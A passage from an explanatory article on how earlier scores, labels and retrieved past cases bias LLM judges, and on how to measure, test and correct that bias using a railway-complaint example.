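| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in rating lies below zero, although the drops for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B are tiny. The effect on acceptance depends on how many ratings lie near the threshold. Gemma-2-9B's average rating fell much less than DeepSeek-R1's, but its acceptance rate fell slightly more.

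All eight models are now old. The results suggest no simple trend with size, since the smallest Llama model reacted more than the two larger ones. Claude's interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25. The effect also varied with the text, and the average drop across judges was 0.05 for code review and about 0.3 for the other kinds of task.

Even where a judge's average rating with no history was between 3 and 4.5, it fell by 0.23 on average, so the lack of room to rise above 5 does not fully explain the drop.

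### The size of the score or its presence

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's ratings of one piece of creative writing, adding an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 to the prompt. Without an earlier score, the probability that the rating would begin with a 5 was 93%. With one, this probability fell to almost zero, and a rating beginning with a 4 became almost certain. The size of the earlier score made practically no difference.

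The drop seems to be a reaction to the presence of an earlier score more than an adjustment from its value. If the model were adjusting from the value, a 1.0 should have lowered the rating more than a 3.9, but it didn't. Calling the text a revision, without giving an earlier score, also lowered the average rating, from 5.00 with no history to 4.80. With an earlier score, the average was 4.36.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the probabilities cover only the digit before the decimal point, so they would not show a change from 4.2 to 4.6. Second, the size of the earlier score did matter on one of the summaries, where GPT-4.1's rating rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. A straight line with that slope gives an average rating of about 3.4 after a 1.0 and about 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with 4.25 with no history. On this summary, a low earlier score had a large effect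 and a high one almost none, as expected from ordinary anchoring.

The experiment also lacks a control that Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves say it needs: an irrelevant number in the same template. If "File number: 2.3" lowered ratings as much as "Prior score: 2.3", the effect would have little to do with the meaning of the score. The attempt number may also have lowered the ratings, because "Attempt: 4" suggests that somebody has already rejected the text three times.

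The researchers also tried no earlier score above 3.99, since a text that passes would not come back for revision. Most earlier scores were therefore lower than the judge's own rating, which made it hard to tell whether the judge was moving towards the earlier score or marking down rejected work. An earlier score of 5 on a mediocre text would separate the two, because a judge that moves towards the earlier score would raise its rating, while one that distrusts revisions would lower it.

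### Wrong labels on business messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested categories, using 441 messages from a system that checks companies' messaging campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, Llama-3-8B, had been right about only 219 of them.

GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. With no history in the prompt, it corrected 48 of them (21.62%). When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, it corrected only 25 (11.26%). Calling the case a revision without showing the label did not lower the rate (22.97%).

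For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with one of the two wrong ones, chosen at random. With no history, GPT-4.1 got 167 of these messages right. When it saw the wrong label, it changed 17 of those verdicts (10.18%) to that label.

This second group gives better evidence than the ratings that the content of the earlier verdict matters. The published percentages imply that GPT-4.1's use of the wrong label it was shown rose from 25 messages to 41, while its use of the other wrong label only rose from 27 to 28. If the mere presence of an earlier verdict had made the model less certain, its new errors should have been split between the two wrong labels.

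### Scores that belong to other cases

All these scores and labels belonged to the item under review. A retrieved example carries the rating of a different item, and the new item may deserve a different rating. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this more relevant situation in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave a judge a written policy, a refund request or claim, and three past cases, and changed either the decisions or the facts in the past cases.

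In one request, a customer wants a refund for a cooperative game after an update removed the cooperative mode. They bought it nine days ago and have played for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. The model also saw three past cases, which were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never approved the request in six tries when all three cases were marked "deny", but approved it every time when the same cases were marked "approve".

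The table shows how often DeepSeek approved 65 such requests, under paraphrases of nine public policies. All 65 were close calls, which DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

| Decision shown with the past cases | Past cases that deserve approval | Past cases that deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

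Changing the decisions in the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on average. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial. One explanation is that three hours of play seems long when the three past customers each played for under two. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points respectively.

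People judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. The facts had about as large an effect on the requests these people would approve as on those they would deny, so the effect was not simply a correction. This is consistent with an older experiment in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which four models rated the relevance of several documents in one prompt. The models mostly rated later documents lower when the earlier ones were highly relevant than when they were irrelevant.

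A past complaint rated 5 could therefore affect the railway's rating of the broken lift in two ways. The 5 would pull the new rating up, but the seriousness of the past complaint could make the lift seem trivial by comparison. The two effects need not cancel out. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests without past cases, 44.1% when it saw correctly approved cases, and 28.7% when it saw correctly denied ones, so even a library without errors can change how strict a judge is.

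Changing the past decisions moved approval by 42.7 points when the cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9.0 points in the same run when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. This fits Long and colleagues' finding that similarity strengthens the influence of an example's label. It also suggests that most of the effect isn't anchoring in the strict sense, because a judge that followed any label in view would also follow the labels of less similar cases. However, the two sets of cases also differed in their facts and in the rules that decided them.

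The evidence is weaker for numerical ratings of other texts than for the approvals and denials that Yao and colleagues used. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed judge models a reference answer to the same question with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give similar scores to the answer under review. The reference text changed along with its score, so the number may not be the only cause. But a poor reference answer should make the answer under review look better by comparison, so the shift towards low scores probably came from the number. The models' scores agreed best with human ratings when the reference answer had the full score of 5.

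A score on an unrelated item can even improve a model's judgements. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 questions and measured how often the best answer scored highest. Including one scored answer to a different question in the prompt raised this rate from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%, even when that question came from another category. The gain disappeared when they averaged eight scores per answer. Their measure would also miss most anchoring, because an example score that lowered all four ratings equally would not change which answer scored highest.

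Earlier verdicts in the same conversation seem to have a smaller effect than the labels of near-copies. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, comments and meals in conversations where 90% of the earlier verdicts, all on other items, were the same. The new verdicts shifted by about five percentage points on average, and by more on items the model was unsure about. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier verdicts, but the reported average is negative, which by the paper's formula would mean a shift away from them.

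### What other people said about the question

A judge can also see opinions instead of scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer with and without seeing six named people's views on the question. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split.

On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the people were right and lower ones when they were wrong, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two other judges did the reverse. It is hard to tell which judges followed the people's views, because the analysis doesn't record whether the rated answer agreed with those views. For example, a judge that learns from the people should lower its rating when they are right and the rated answer is wrong.

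Extra context can improve a judge as well as mislead it. Without help, four of the judges scored correct answers 1.59 points higher than wrong ones on a five-point scale. When Guerra and colleagues showed them the correct answer, the gap grew to 3.30 points.

### When following an earlier score is reasonable

An earlier judgement can be evidence, so moving towards it is not always a mistake. Suppose that a judge's own rating and an earlier one are both right on average and make independent errors. The most accurate combination is then a weighted average:

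$$\hat{r} = (1-w)\,r_{\text{own}} + w\,r_{\text{earlier}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{own}} + \sigma^2_{\text{earlier}}}$$

Here σ² is the average squared error of each rating. If the judge would give a 4 by itself and the earlier rating was a 2, the best answer is 3 when both are equally reliable, and about 3.3 when the earlier rating has twice the judge's average squared error.

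The scores were random and so deserved no weight, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not tell the judges this, and the words "Prior score" suggest that somebody had assessed the text. A person given the same form might well have taken the score seriously.

Such trust can be justified, as it was for the business messages. According to the published figures, GPT-4.1 with no history classified 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than the old classifier's 219. When the two disagreed, GPT-4.1 was right 48 times, the classifier 52 times and neither 28 times. There was therefore no good reason to prefer GPT-4.1's verdicts to the classifier's real labels. The experiment measured only the harm from this trust, because every label GPT-4.1 saw was wrong.

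This defence covers only some of what the judges did. A sensible judge would lower its rating more after seeing an earlier score of 1.0 than after seeing a 3.9. GPT-4.1 did so on the summary but apparently not on the creative text. The prompt also described the text as a revision, so the earlier score presumably applied to a previous draft and should have counted for less.

Even when a judge has good reason to trust an earlier score, relying on it can defeat the purpose of a second opinion. A judge that defers to old verdicts will find fewer errors when a company has it check them. If the company then averages the old and new ratings, the old one influences the result twice. In such cases it is best to leave the old score out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend. That is harder with retrieved examples, because their ratings are much of the reason for showing them.

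### Warnings, reasoning and second checks

If an earlier score has to stay in the prompt, the easiest remedy, an instruction to the model, may not be enough. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave three older OpenAI models a low or high hint, sometimes another person's prediction, before asking them to estimate quantities such as temperatures and share prices. Telling the models to reason step by step, ignore the hint or reflect on their answer did not remove the hint's effect. Lou and Sun recommend giving hints from several angles, which for a judge would mean showing both low and high ratings.

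Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions with GPT-4.1. One was to assess each criterion separately before giving a verdict, and the other was to disregard earlier scores and revision details. The table shows the results for the summary and for the 219 messages that the old classifier got right.

| Instruction | Rating of the summary: no history → earlier score | Accuracy on messages: no history → wrong label | Correct verdicts that changed to the wrong label |
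|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 4.3% |

On these messages, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, though a few verdicts still changed to the wrong label. On the summary, the rating no longer depended on the size of the earlier score, but it still fell by about as much as before. Oddly, the warning also raised the rating when there was no history. Step-by-step reasoning made the drop on the summary larger, and on the messages it did not clearly differ from giving no instruction.

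Both instructions look better on the messages the classifier got wrong. When shown the wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of these messages with either instruction and 11.3% with neither. But the label still reduced corrections, since without it GPT-4.1 corrected 36.9% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.7% with the warning. The contrast between categories and scores is also uncertain, because the result for scores comes from one model's ratings of a single summary.

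Reasoning weakens the influence of retrieved labels but doesn't remove it. Yao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on requests under invented policies. Changing the decisions on near-copies of these requests moved approval by 37.5 points when the model could think before answering, compared with 55.1 points when it couldn't.

They also tested a remedy made for case libraries, in which a second model decides each retrieved case again from its facts and replaces the stored label. When a quarter of the stored labels were wrong at random, using them unchecked shifted decisions about 18 points toward the errors. When the wrong labels were concentrated among the cases most likely to be retrieved, the shift was about 40 points. Deciding the cases again kept the shift under 10 points in both situations. Hiding the labels worked about as well against random errors (3 points) but less well against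 concentrated ones (17 points).

The second model also made errors. Yao and colleagues had chosen in advance a measure that counts those errors, and on it the check reduced the shift by only 31% to 50%, short of their goal of 70%. The check also suits some libraries better than others. A model can recheck a refund against written rules, but if it decides a community's old moderation cases again, it may replace the members' standards with its own.

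## How to measure what the examples did to a judgement

Suppose the railway adds retrieved complaints to its judge's prompt and accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. The judge may be applying the scale better, or it may be repeating the most common rating among the retrieved cases. Some verdicts may also have become worse. To find out, an evaluator can run the judge several times on the same complaints, changing one feature of the prompt each time.

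### Five comparisons

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or none | Whether the prompt includes past cases | The instructions and the permitted labels |
| Original or changed labels | The labels on the examples | The text and order of the examples |
| Retrieved or random examples | How closely the examples resemble the item | The number of examples and the sequence of their labels |
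| Labels alone or with explanations | Whether each example includes a reason | The examples, their labels and their order |
| One group of raters or another | Who judged the stored cases | The stored cases and the search |

The items under review must also stay the same in every run, as the answers did when Ahmad and colleagues varied their judge's examples.

Removing the examples from a prompt can also remove other things. In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, a lookup tool supplied the past cases, so a prompt without cases also lacked the tool's reply. The researchers therefore added a control in which the tool ran but found nothing. Compared with this control, showing DeepSeek past cases that deserved approval, without their decisions, lowered its approval rate by 22 percentage points. Cases that deserved denial made no clear difference.

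Changing the labels on the retrieved examples shows how much those labels influence a model's judgement. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had two older models classify political texts with the help of retrieved examples, then swapped two labels, such as "protest" and "rally", throughout the examples. The table shows how many of the models' verdicts of "protest" or "rally" switched to the other label.

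| Texts and swapped labels | Mistral-7B: examples only → with definitions | Llama-3.3-70B: examples only → with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| US protest news (protest, rally) | 64% → 44% | 69% → 20% |
| Violence in Pakistan (assassination, terrorism) | 70% → 65% | 89% → 79% |
| Party manifestos (welfare, environment) | 45% → 26% | 71% → 9% |

Written definitions weakened the influence of the labels a lot on some texts and very little on others. The prompts with definitions also listed the permitted labels, which may have helped. This measure only counts changes, so it needs no reference labels, but it also can't show whether following the original labels was a good idea.

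The effect of similarity is harder to isolate. On the reports from Pakistan, Mistral's weighted F1 (an average over the categories that gives common ones more weight) was 0.55 with definitions alone, 0.64 with random examples added and 0.77 with the nearest ones. But typically about three-quarters of the nearest examples had the same label, so they differed from the random ones in their labels as well as their similarity.

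Balancing the retrieved labels causes a different problem, because the balanced examples can be less similar to the item being judged. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had models classify rows of data, such as credit records, using eight examples with balanced labels picked from the 32 nearest. Two models were 7.5 and 10.6 points less accurate than with the eight nearest, but the balanced examples were also less similar to the item, which may explain some of the drop.

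A stricter control would draw random cases for each item with the same labels as the retrieved ones. If the retrieved complaints have ratings of 4, 2 and 2, the control prompt gets a random complaint rated 4, followed by two random complaints rated 2. A judge that does equally well with the random cases is probably treating the labels as votes and ignoring the content of the cases.

For explanations, it helps to add a third run with the reasons swapped between examples, as Dhaini and colleagues did.

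An evaluator comparing two groups of raters should have both groups judge the same stored cases. The evaluator can then repeat the comparison on a subset of those cases for which the two groups gave each rating the same number of times. Any difference that remains depends on which cases each group rated low, rather than on how many.

### Following right and wrong examples

For each item, let *a* be the label that the examples point to, meaning the one that a nearest-neighbour vote would choose. Let *y* be the reference label and *ŷ* the judge's verdict. The judge then has two *following rates*:

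$$F_{\text{right}} = P(\hat{y} = a \mid a = y) \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = P(\hat{y} = a \mid a \neq y)$$

Two rates are useful here: how often the judge gives the label its examples point to when that label is right, and how often it does so when that label is wrong. A judge that uses its examples with discretion has a high first rate and a low second one. If both rates are high, the judge is mostly copying its examples.

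Suppose the railway's judge sorts 200 complaints into "serious" and "not serious". The examples point to the right answer for 150 complaints and the wrong one for the other 50. The table shows how many complaints each method gets right.

| Method | Examples right (150 complaints) | Examples wrong (50 complaints) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, zero-shot | 105 | 35 | 70% |
| Judge with examples | 141 | 15 | 78% |
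| Nearest-neighbour vote | 150 | 0 | 75% |

When the judge saw the examples, it agreed with them on 94% of the complaints where they were right and 70% of those where they were wrong. Part of this agreement was coincidence, because the judge gave the same answers on 70% and 30% of these complaints, respectively, without seeing any examples. Showing the examples therefore raised agreement by 24 points where they were right and by 40 points where they were wrong.

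Accuracy rose only because the examples were right three times as often as they were wrong. If they were right for just half of the complaints and the judge followed them at the same rates, accuracy would be 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 30%, or 62%, which is worse than zero-shot. The examples must be right for 62.5% of complaints to match zero-shot accuracy. A railway that knows both rates can estimate how bad its library may become before the judge would do better without it. It can't estimate this from the 78% accuracy alone.

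With more than two labels, a judge can reject a wrong example's label and still choose another wrong one, so the evaluator needs to report accuracy as well as how often the judge follows the examples. On a numerical scale, the evaluator can count how often the examples move a rating towards their average rating and away from the reference.

### What the judge adds to a vote

In the invented test, the judge with examples beats the vote by three points, overruling it correctly on 15 complaints and wrongly on 9. Wang and colleagues counted such overrides on 19 datasets, comparing four models with a vote that gives closer cases more weight. On one set of credit records, Gemma 3 12B and the vote were each right on 73.6% of the records. But only the model was right on 4.8% of them, and only the vote was right on another 4.8%.

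Averaged over all the datasets, the vote was right 85.5% of the time and the best model, Gemma 3 27B, 85.3%. When the most common label had four of the eight examples, three of the four models beat the vote, by up to 3.6 points, but all four did worse than the vote when that label had five to seven.

Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in texts, although their models usually beat the vote slightly overall. On manifesto sentences for which the two leading labels had almost equal support, Mistral was right 48% of the time and the vote 29%. When all the examples agreed, Mistral was right 83% of the time and the vote 94%. The vote alone achieved 75% of Mistral's gain from retrieval on the manifesto test set and 93% on the test set of reports from Pakistan.

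Results for unanimous and divided examples are therefore worth reporting separately. A judge that agrees with unanimous examples may simply be right, so divided ones are a better test of whether it copies the majority. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini's answers still mostly matched the vote when the examples had different labels.

### How certain the result is

Kapetanovic and colleagues collected many thousands of ratings in their test of random earlier scores, but these covered only 20 texts. Another hundred ratings of the same text show more precisely how a judge treats that text, but not how it treats other texts. The researchers therefore based their intervals on the texts, which made Claude-4.5-Sonnet's interval wide despite its 24,000 ratings.

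Sometimes even the items are not independent of one another. The 65 requests that Yao and colleagues tested came under only nine policies, and requests under the same policy have much in common. Changing the decisions on near-copies of a different request had a 9-point effect. The p-value for this effect is 0.003 if each request counts as independent evidence, but 0.055 if each policy does.

Every item gets a verdict with and without examples, so the evaluator can compare the two item by item. Suppose that in the invented test the examples corrected 36 verdicts and made 20 correct ones wrong. *McNemar's test* uses only the complaints on which something changed, and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way. For 36 against 20, this p-value is about 0.04. For the judge's 15 good and 9 bad overrides of the vote, it is about 0.31,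 so the railway has no good evidence that its judge is better than a vote.

A *bootstrap interval* gives a range of plausible values for the gain. A program draws 200 complaints at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each complaint's two verdicts together and recalculates the gain. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which here runs from about 1 to 15 points.

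Smaller effects take more items to detect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of reducing bias in judges that choose between two answers. With 400 pairs, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was four to five points.

Soumik also made 20 comparisons, among which one p-value below 0.05 is expected by chance. Five were below 0.05, and three of those remained significant after the *Holm correction*, which sets the strictest limit for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. The fourth smallest was 0.004, above its limit of 0.05/17, or about 0.003. A test plan with five comparisons, several judges and several groups of people needs a correction of this kind or a single main comparison chosen in advance.

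A bootstrap over items treats the examples as fixed. To draw conclusions about random examples in general, the evaluator must also repeat the test with several randomly chosen sets of examples and resample those sets along with the items. Ahmad and colleagues found differences of up to 18 points between sets.

Finally, the evaluator should break the errors down by group. Suppose that 40 of the railway's 200 complaints come from wheelchair users, and that the examples are wrong for 30 of these because staff used to file every broken lift under "equipment fault". If the judge follows its examples about equally often for everyone, its accuracy on wheelchair users' complaints falls from 70% (28 of 40) to 45% (18 of 40). Its accuracy on all other passengers' complaints rises from 70% to 86%, which is enough to raise overall accuracy by eight points.

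### Leakage between the library and the test

*Leakage* occurs when the library contains information about the test items that it would not have in real use. The most obvious example is when a passenger sends the same complaint twice, and one copy ends up in the library and the other in the test set. Two passengers' complaints about the same incident can have the same effect. Leakage is less obvious when the library and the test set contain different cases from the same passenger or employee. A passenger's complaints tend to share a subject and a style, and an employee's ratings share that employee's habits.

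Filtering out similar texts may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues removed exact copies from their library, then found that excluding every example with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more to the test item changed F1 by at most 0.008. But when they excluded examples from the same party's manifesto, Mistral's F1 on the test set fell from 0.55 to 0.48 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.52, about half of each model's improvement over a prompt with definitions alone.

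Whether examples from the same manifesto count as leakage depends on how people will use the system. A researcher who has labelled half a manifesto by hand can reasonably use those labels for the rest. Someone starting on a new party's manifesto has no such examples, so only the stricter test, which excludes them, predicts how well the judge will do.

The railway could split its complaints like this:

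1. Choose a cut-off date. Earlier complaints can enter the library, and later ones can enter the test set.
2. Divide the passengers at random into two groups, and do the same with the staff who rate complaints. The library takes complaints for which both the passenger and the rater are in the first group, and the test set takes those for which both are in the second.
3. Search the library for near-copies of the test items and for other reports of the same incidents, and remove them.
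4. Use a separate set of complaints to choose the prompt and the number of examples. Then run the test once.

This wastes a lot of data. Suppose that a quarter of 12,000 complaints arrived after the cut-off and that each group contains half of the passengers and half of the staff. If staff handle complaints at random, about 2,250 cases remain for the library and 750 for the test, and the other 9,000 go unused. A judge may also do worse with such a small library than with the full one. A second test with a random split and a library of the same size shows how much the stricter split lowers accuracy. If the rules changed after the cut-off, though, some of that drop will come from outdated ratings.

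When a judge is supposed to predict one person's ratings, the library and the test should be split only by date, not by person. A judge predicting Priya's ratings, for example, needs her earlier ones in its library.

### What to use as the reference

Accuracy and the following rates are only as reliable as the reference labels. As with Reddit moderation, the labels should come from new raters who haven't seen the old decisions.

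New raters can disagree too, or may be answering a different question from the judge. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish a *reliable* measurement, which gives consistent results when repeated, from a *valid* one, which measures what it is meant to measure. They argue that researchers often assume human ratings are valid and check only whether judges agree with them.

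Chehbouni and colleagues give SummEval as one example. It is a collection of news summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to test judges. The human raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. In three later papers, judges rated summaries singly or in pairs, on scales from 1–3 to 1–100, and only one of the papers used the original definition of fluency. If such a judge disagrees with the human raters, the different instructions may be the reason. Agreement can also be misleading. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that when human ratings are very uncertain, a judge's correlation with them can look higher than it should.

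The best way to handle disagreement between raters depends on what the judge is for. If one standard should apply to every passenger, the raters can discuss the disputed complaints and agree on a label for each. The evaluator should still report the judge's accuracy on these complaints separately, because a different panel might have chosen different labels. If the judge is supposed to predict personal preferences, each person's own rating is the reference, so the raters don't need to agree.

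### Correcting the scores afterwards

If a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, correcting its verdicts may be easier than improving its examples. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, tested a simple correction on 29 tasks with three models that are now old. For each task, they usually took 100 items with human labels and fitted a matrix *W* that turns the judge's labels into human ones:

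$$\widehat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \|ZW - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_F^2$$

Each row of *Z* stands for one item, with a 1 for the label the judge gave it and a 0 for every other label. *Y* records the human labels in the same way, and the double bars with an *F* and a 2 mean the sum of the squared entries. Because the researchers set *λ* close to zero, the result is in effect a look-up table that replaces each verdict with the label people most often gave to items with that verdict. If the railway's raters usually gave a 2 to complaints that the judge rated 3, every 3 becomes a 2.

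The paper reports that agreement with human raters improved by 142% on average, but two tasks account for most of that. On the fluency of summaries, agreement rose from 3–5% to about 80%. On classifying replies to medical questions, it rose from 6–11% to 68–80%, largely because the models had answered "non-serious" where a nurse chose "not medical". Without these two tasks, the average improvement in the published results is less than 30%. Claude 3 Sonnet's median gain over all 29 tasks was about five percentage points.

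Some of the gain may come from guessing the most common label. After the correction, all three models scored about 80% on fluency and about 85% on the risk level of medical questions, although their scores had differed before. Scores would converge like this if the table turned nearly every verdict into the label that people used most. One could check for this with Cohen's kappa, but not with accuracy alone.

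On four of the six tasks with several raters, the corrected judges agreed with individual raters more often than the raters agreed with each other. Even a judge that gives every answer the same score can do this. If each answer gets a 4 from 60% of raters and a 3 from the other 40%, two raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a judge that always gives a 4 agrees with a rater 60% of the time.

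Still, the correction helped more than a few examples did. Adding one example of each label to the prompt changed average agreement by between −1.4% and 1.1%, depending on the model. These examples were fixed, so we can't conclude much about retrieved ones from this comparison. A table fitted to coherence ratings on one dataset also improved coherence ratings on three others for all three models, so a company may not need new labels for every closely related task.

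But this kind of correction can't undo harmful copying. If the examples lead the judge to give a 2 to both a stranded wheelchair user's complaint and a complaint about a stale sandwich, the table will give both the same new rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) similarly argues that when a company replaces one judge model with another, no single mapping can restore the old order if the new model ranks the items differently. The paper recommends correcting the scores only when their overall level has shifted, and judging the items again when their order has changed.

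Retrieved examples can easily change the order, because each item comes with its own examples and some mislead the judge more than others. The railway should therefore check whether the judge errs in the same direction for wheelchair users as for everyone else before relying on a correction. It also needs to fit the table to complaints that are in neither the library nor the test set, and refit it whenever the library changes substantially.
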